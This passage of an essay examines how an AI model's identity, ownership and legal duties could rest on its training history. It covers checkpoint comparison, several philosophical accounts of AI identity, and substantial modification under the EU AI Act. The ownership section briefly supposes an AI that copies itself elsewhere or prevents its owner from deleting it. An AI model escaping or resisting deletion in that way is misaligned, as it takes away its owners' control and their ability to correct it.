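A new feature in a crosscoder shows that two states of a model differ. Researchers can add or remove the feature to test whether it affects the model's behaviour, as Minder and colleagues did. But changing a finished model this way cannot show which data produced the feature, just as recognising that a model is a saboteur does not reveal which part of its training made it one.

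Comparing checkpoints that are closer together narrows down when a change happened. The last eight that Ge and colleagues used are spaced about 13,700 steps apart, so a feature that appears between two of them could have come from any of those steps. If a developer saved the states immediately before and after one step, and recomputation confirmed the step, we would know that the step produced the difference between them.

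Even then, the step may not be why the final model has the feature, because later steps can make up for a missing one, as the second step partly does in the one-weight network. If someone had replaced one batch around step 1,000 of Pythia's training with other ordinary text, the features starting to form would probably have formed anyway.

Controlled retraining can settle such questions. A researcher copies the model state from just before the change and trains the copies with the same settings and batches, except that one copy gets different data in place of the suspected cause. Another copy should lose an equal amount of unrelated data, to rule out the effect of changing the data at all. Lee and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind, in which a model failed every test problem after they removed worked examples. They measured only whether the skill appeared. Comparing the copies' features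 would also show what the model had failed to learn, and restoring a missing feature by hand would test whether its absence explained the failure.

Comparing successive states could help explain a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the model's activations into words and found that it represented the user as a native speaker of that language well before it switched. This led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. The explanation is convincing because such data would reward guessing the user's native language. The direct test would be to return to a checkpoint from before the model saw the faulty pairs and continue training with the answers translated. If the pairs were the cause, both the foreign-language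 replies and the internal guesses about the user's native language should become much rarer.

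## Whether identity, ownership and legal duties can rest on causal history

Ziesche and Yampolskiy had practical reasons for asking when an AI remains the same AI. A company can't track a patent or property claim without knowing which system it covers. Someone who does business with an AI, or worries about the welfare of a sentient one, also needs to know whether it is the same one as before. Under their definition, the answer depends on the causal chain between states. Recomputation can confirm that chain for a well-recorded run, but some cases of identity remain unclear even when every training step is known.

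### Copies, mergers and resets

Suppose a developer makes two copies of a model and trains them on different data. Ziesche and Yampolskiy hold that each copy is the same AI as the original, but that the copies are not the same AI as each other. This conflicts with the ordinary logic of identity, in which two things identical to a third must be identical to each other.

People who base an AI's identity on its causal history could explain copying with the multiple-occupancy view, which some philosophers apply to people who divide in two. On this view, two AIs already share the same weights before the weights are copied, as two railway routes share a track until it forks, and each replica is identical to only one of them. This avoids the contradiction of two distinct replicas both being identical to one original, but it makes the number of AIs in a data centre today depend on how many copies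 somebody makes next year.

Ziesche and Yampolskiy treat mergers the same way, so a merged AI is continuous with each of its parents. But their definition requires the cause to be a state of "one specific AI", and a merged model has several such causes. By these rules, the three separately trained copies that were averaged to make the smallest OLMo 2 model were different AIs, yet the averaged model is the same AI as each of them. Even a perfect record of the branches and the averaging would not resolve this conflict.

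On their account, an AI that someone switches off and on again keeps its identity because it resumes from the state in which it stopped. They compare this to cutting and pasting a file, and replication to copying and pasting. In practice, a computer usually starts a model by copying its weights from a file that stays in place, and a hundred servers can do this at once. Each server gets its weights from the file in the same way, whether we describe the result as one AI restarting or as a hundred replicas.

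A less obvious problem is that, by the rule for replicas, resetting an AI to an earlier state makes it a different AI. Suppose the one-weight network has gone from 0 to 1 to 2.5. Its developer restores the weight of 1 and trains on the datum 0, which moves the weight to 0.5. Ziesche and Yampolskiy say that the AI keeps its identity, because it has returned to a state it was once in, and each later state causes the next. That is true of 1 and 0.5, but the weight of 2.5 played no part in producing 0.5. Those two states are related like two replicas of one original, so they belong to different AIs, and someone who used the AI just before the reset is using a different one just afterwards.

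### Offspring and outside interference

An AI can also create other AIs, for example by designing new networks. Ziesche and Yampolskiy deny that these children share their parent's identity, because a child contains random bits that the parent did not compute. But ordinary training also uses random bits, for instance to shuffle the data and, in reinforcement learning, to choose among possible answers. If outside randomness were enough to make a new AI, most AIs would become new ones at their next training step.

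Computers also usually calculate their "random" numbers from a seed. If a parent AI ran such a generator itself, it would have computed all of its child's random bits, so the randomness would no longer be a reason to call the child a different AI. A better reason is that a child normally starts from its own initial weights, and the parent influences it only through its design or data. This reason doesn't apply if an AI makes a child by copying its own weights and adding a little noise. The result might differ from the parent no more than a model differs from itself one training step earlier.

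The last case is outside interference. Ziesche and Yampolskiy hold that an AI's identity changes when someone puts it into a state that its previous state did not exclusively cause. Taken literally, this would mean that every training step changes the AI's identity, since each step also depends on data. They acknowledge this and reply that only "severe manipulations" interrupt continuity, but they do not say how severe a manipulation must be.

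The one-weight network suggests a possible measure. At a learning rate of 0.5, half of the old weight survives each step. At a learning rate of 1, the update becomes

$$w \leftarrow w + 1\,(y-w) = y$$

and the old weight has no influence at all on the new one. We could call a change severe if less than a tenth of the old state survives it. But after ten ordinary steps at a rate of 0.5, the starting weight counts for only 1/1,024 of its original value, although none of the steps was severe. A hacker could therefore replace an AI gradually without ever ending its identity.

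Ziesche and Yampolskiy also consider who makes the change. They argue that an AI cannot change its own identity, however much of its code it rewrites, because its earlier state caused the later one. If a hacker made the same edit, it might end the AI's identity. Yet in *Unownability of AI*, Yampolskiy argues that continuous self-improvement would make it "impossible to claim that current AI is the same as original AI". A verified history would show what each change was and who made it, but it could not settle this disagreement about what sort of change an AI's identity can survive.

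### Six authentication factors

Ziesche and Yampolskiy borrow their second method from multi-factor authentication, in which a bank might ask for a password and a fingerprint before giving access to an account. Under this method, which does not use the causal chain, an AI would have to pass six tests to count as the same AI as an earlier one.

| Factor | What the AI would have to show | Would an exact copy on another computer pass? |
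|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Answers that an examiner cannot tell from the earlier AI's | Yes |
| Physical biometric | A watermark or fingerprint in the model | Yes |
| Behavioural biometric | The ability to repeat some distinctive past behaviour, such as drawing an image in its own style | Yes |
| Ownership | Possession of a unique item | Only if it also has the item |
| Location | The expected place in some computer's hardware | No |
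| Guardian | Confirmation from its makers, users or other AIs | Depends on the witness |

None of these tests requires a training record or an explanation of the network, so they could be applied to a network that no one can explain. But they contradict several of Ziesche and Yampolskiy's verdicts. In their view, an AI keeps its identity when it moves to new hardware or learns a great deal. Yet the move could make it fail the location test, and an examiner could easily distinguish it from its earlier self after that much learning. An AI without legal personhood also could not own anything, so it could not pass all six tests.

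The factors are more useful as separate pieces of evidence for the causal chain than as a replacement for it. Matching neurons can support a claim that one model descends from another, and a developer's signed training record is a kind of guardian's testimony.

### Identity as function and trustworthiness

A different approach removes the chain from the definition. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, defines an AI system's identity by what it is for and how well it does it. The system's techno-function is the technical task its designers intended, such as predicting credit risk. Its trustworthiness profile is the set of commitments it has to meet, such as accuracy above 90% or a limit on errors for each demographic group. Its trustworthiness level, $\tau$, summarises how well it is meeting them. In one of Ferrario's examples, accuracy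 is the only commitment:

$$\tau(t)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if accuracy is at least }90\%\\ 0.5 & \text{if accuracy is at least }70\%\text{ but below }90\%\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Two systems $x$ and $y$ are identical at time $t$ if they have the same function and profile, and $\tau_x(t)=\tau_y(t)$. One system persists from $t_1$ to $t_2$ if its function and profile are the same at both times and $\tau_x(t_1)=\tau_x(t_2)$.

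Ferrario's account can give the opposite answer to the causal account. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic tool is right 92% of the time. The hospital starts receiving different kinds of patients, and the tool's accuracy falls to 88%, although nobody has changed its weights. The tool is still the same AI on the causal account, but it has not persisted on Ferrario's, because its level has dropped from 1 to 0.5.

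The reverse can also happen. Ferrario describes two parcel-sorting machines in a warehouse that use different deep learning models. If they have the same task, commitments and level, they are identical as sorting robots, though neither descends from the other. Ferrario says the warehouse's managers find this hard to accept, since the machines differ in design and maintenance costs. Their objection is reasonable, because if one machine starts crushing parcels, somebody has to find out which one and what is wrong with its model, and knowing that the two are identical as sorting robots doesn't help.

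Ferrario's account still depends partly on history. In another example, a bug lowers the trustworthiness level of a fitness app, and engineers restore it by replacing the app's model. The formula compares only two moments, so it would count the app before the bug and after the repair as the same. Ferrario nevertheless concludes that the original app did not persist, because he also requires an unbroken path of proper functioning between the two moments. Testers can record this history of performance without repeating any training or explaining any weights. The account therefore suits an investigator less well than a doctor who wants to know whether she can rely on a tool as she did last month.

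### Owning what nobody can explain

Yampolskiy argues that a person who owns something intangible must be able to show that they control it, and that control requires understanding how it works and predicting what it will do. He thinks advanced AIs are unexplainable and unpredictable, and concludes that nobody can control them, and so nobody can own them.

The argument confuses control over a thing with control over its behaviour. The owner of a racehorse often can't predict whether it will refuse a fence, or explain why it did. She owns it because she has the right to keep it, sell it and stop others from riding it. A company can likewise store, license or delete a file of weights that nobody there understands. Yampolskiy's worry is more serious for an AI that could copy itself elsewhere or stop its owner from deleting it. But the problem would then be that the AI had escaped, not that nobody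 could explain it, and the owner of a horse normally still owns it after it runs away.

Yampolskiy also doubts that owners could prove their claims. He points out that watermarks can be removed, and that showing a model learned from the owner's dataset proves little if much of the data is public. He objects to proof-of-learning because a thief could train the stolen model further, creating intermediate states that the original owner doesn't know. He thinks this would invalidate the owner's claim.

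Suppose the owner of the one-weight network publishes a commitment to the states 0, 1 and 2.5. A thief then takes the model and trains it on the datum 3, which moves the weight to 2.75. The owner cannot document that last step, but she can show how the model reached 2.5 and that she had the record before the theft. The thief would have to invent a history for 2.5, which is easy with one weight but much harder with billions. For a real model, the owner would also have to show that the thief's version descends from hers. Tests on the weights can often show this, even after heavy further training. The extra training therefore weakens a claim to have made every part of the final model, but not a claim that the thief started from hers.

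Yampolskiy's argument is stronger when thieves never take the weights. They can query a model through its public interface and train their own on the answers, and tests of descent can't reliably prove this form of distillation. He concludes that it is difficult or impossible to establish ownership of AI models "beyond a reasonable doubt", but that is the standard for criminal convictions. Civil courts usually settle property disputes on the balance of probabilities, and many tests of descent produce far stronger evidence than that standard requires.

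Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, bases ownership on traceability instead of explanation. He argues that if an autonomous AI can be traced to an originator, the law should usually apply accession. Accession assigns property by its connection to something already owned, which is why the owner of a cow normally owns her calf. An AI that another AI created without instructions would then belong to the parent's owner. Ziesche and Yampolskiy would call it a different AI from its parent, but its causal link to the parent can still determine who owns it.

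For AIs whose origin nobody can trace, Fagan would often apply first possession. If the software runs on a cloud provider's servers, the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody would own it. If it runs on a server that only one person or company uses, accession would still apply. Where an AI is not worth capturing, the government or charities could offer a bounty. His main concern is that people could otherwise hide their ownership to avoid tax. These are proposals for adapting property law, but under them an AI with an unverifiable history could still have an owner, though perhaps a different one.

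A verified history would not settle every claim. It might show that an engineer trained a model on a company's computers, starting from weights that another company had released under a licence. Who owns the result would depend on the employment contract and the licence.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

Yampolskiy wants to establish ownership partly so that developers can be held responsible, but the law can assign responsibility without establishing who owns the system. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on those who supply or use an AI system, whether or not they own it. The European Commission says on its web page *AI Act* that rules are needed partly because unexplained decisions can make it hard to tell whether a hiring system has treated someone unfairly.

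The Act's requirements for high-risk systems cover uses such as recruitment, border control and some medical devices. Before putting such a system on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks it against requirements for accuracy, data governance and human oversight, among others. These rules do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and gave businesses more time. According to Leaseurope (2026), the rules will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028.

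An assessment applies to the system as it was at the time, so the law also needs a rule for updates. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after the system reaches the market that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The change must also affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose. The law treats a system modified in this way as a new AI system that needs a new assessment. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) points out that regulators and providers must therefore judge whether an updated system is still the same one.

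Ferrario illustrates this with a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it every night for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how it explains its decisions. The hospital's engineers also make changes. Its accuracy stays stable and the provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians think it needs a full reassessment. Under Ziesche and Yampolskiy's definition, retraining would normally leave it the same AI. Under the Act, it may be a new system if the changes were unplanned and affected its compliance.

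Ferrario argues that the Act in effect applies his account of identity over time. Both treat purpose and performance as important, but they differ over the diagnostic tool whose accuracy fell when its patients changed. Under Ferrario's account, the tool did not persist. The Act requires "a change to an AI system", and nobody had changed this one, so the fall in accuracy comes under the provider's monitoring duties. Ferrario also recommends combining accuracy, safety, fairness and other measures into one level, so that a temporary decline in one could be acceptable if the others stayed high. That would prevent trivial alarms, but better accuracy could then hide a breach of the fairness requirements, which the Act doesn't allow.

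### Where routine updates end

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes several changes to a system that ranks job applicants. The employer might retrain it on the latest twelve months of applications, which could slightly shift its performance across demographic groups. The employer might also adjust the scoring weights through the vendor's menu. The vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version. Whether any of these is a substantial modification depends partly on what the first assessment anticipated. For systems that continue to learn, the Act exempts changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance, so providers have a reason to describe future updates as broadly as they can.

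Small updates can also add up, just as ten ordinary training steps can erase a starting weight. Suppose an assessment allows the hiring system to overlook at most 7.5% of suitable applicants from any group, and the system starts by overlooking 6%. Three updates that each add 0.6 percentage points would bring it to 7.8%. Each update looks minor compared with the previous version, but together they exceed the limit. Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically review whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, though he warns that this would make compliance more burdensome. He generally favours leaving routine updates outside the rule. His paper belongs to a series that received support or advice from companies including Apple and Microsoft.

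Sometimes the history of one model is not enough. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate the risk of surgery and a second to detect when patients get worse afterwards. The second system's alarm thresholds depend on the first system's estimates, so an update that makes the first more accurate can make the second less reliable, even though the second system's weights have not changed. General-purpose systems are a further problem because they usually have no original conformity assessment to compare an update with. When Schnurr wrote in June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

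The Act also has no general test for whether two systems are the same at a given time. Ferrario imagines a vendor offering two border-control systems built on the same open-source models, one faster and more expensive than the other. He proposes treating them as the same for regulatory purposes if their intended purpose, trustworthiness profile and current level all match. That could help a buyer decide whether the faster one is worth more. Ferrario also wants to use the test to decide which other systems need repair after an accident, but it is less suitable for that. Authorities would need to know which systems descend from the same faulty model, because systems with different purposes may contain it, and systems that perform equally well may have unrelated models with different faults.

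### The records the Act asks for

The provider of a high-risk system must prepare the technical documentation listed in the Act's Annex IV. As Ferrario summarises it, this covers the system's intended purpose, main components and development process, and how people monitor and control it. It also includes the performance measures and the reasons for choosing them, the risk management system, relevant changes over the system's life and a plan for monitoring it after sale. The system must record events while it is in use. To help compare systems, Ferrario would add details such as test datasets, acceptance thresholds, version identifiers and a history of incidents.

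A provider could supply all this without keeping the exact order of the training data, the random seeds and the checkpoints that recomputation needs. Many legal questions can be answered without them. To find out whether retraining made the hiring system less fair, testers can give the assessed version and the updated one the same applications and compare their errors. They don't have to explain either network, but somebody must have kept the assessed version.

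Fuller records matter when people disagree about what was changed or by whom. If the provider had given the regulator a hash of the assessed weights, anyone with access to the deployed weights could check whether they had changed. A mismatch would reveal a change, but not whether it followed the plan, so a verifier would also need the data and checkpoints from the update. Under the Act, an outsider who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. In the emergency department, a record that separated the nightly retraining from the engineers' changes could therefore determine whether the vendor or the hospital must carry out the new assessment.
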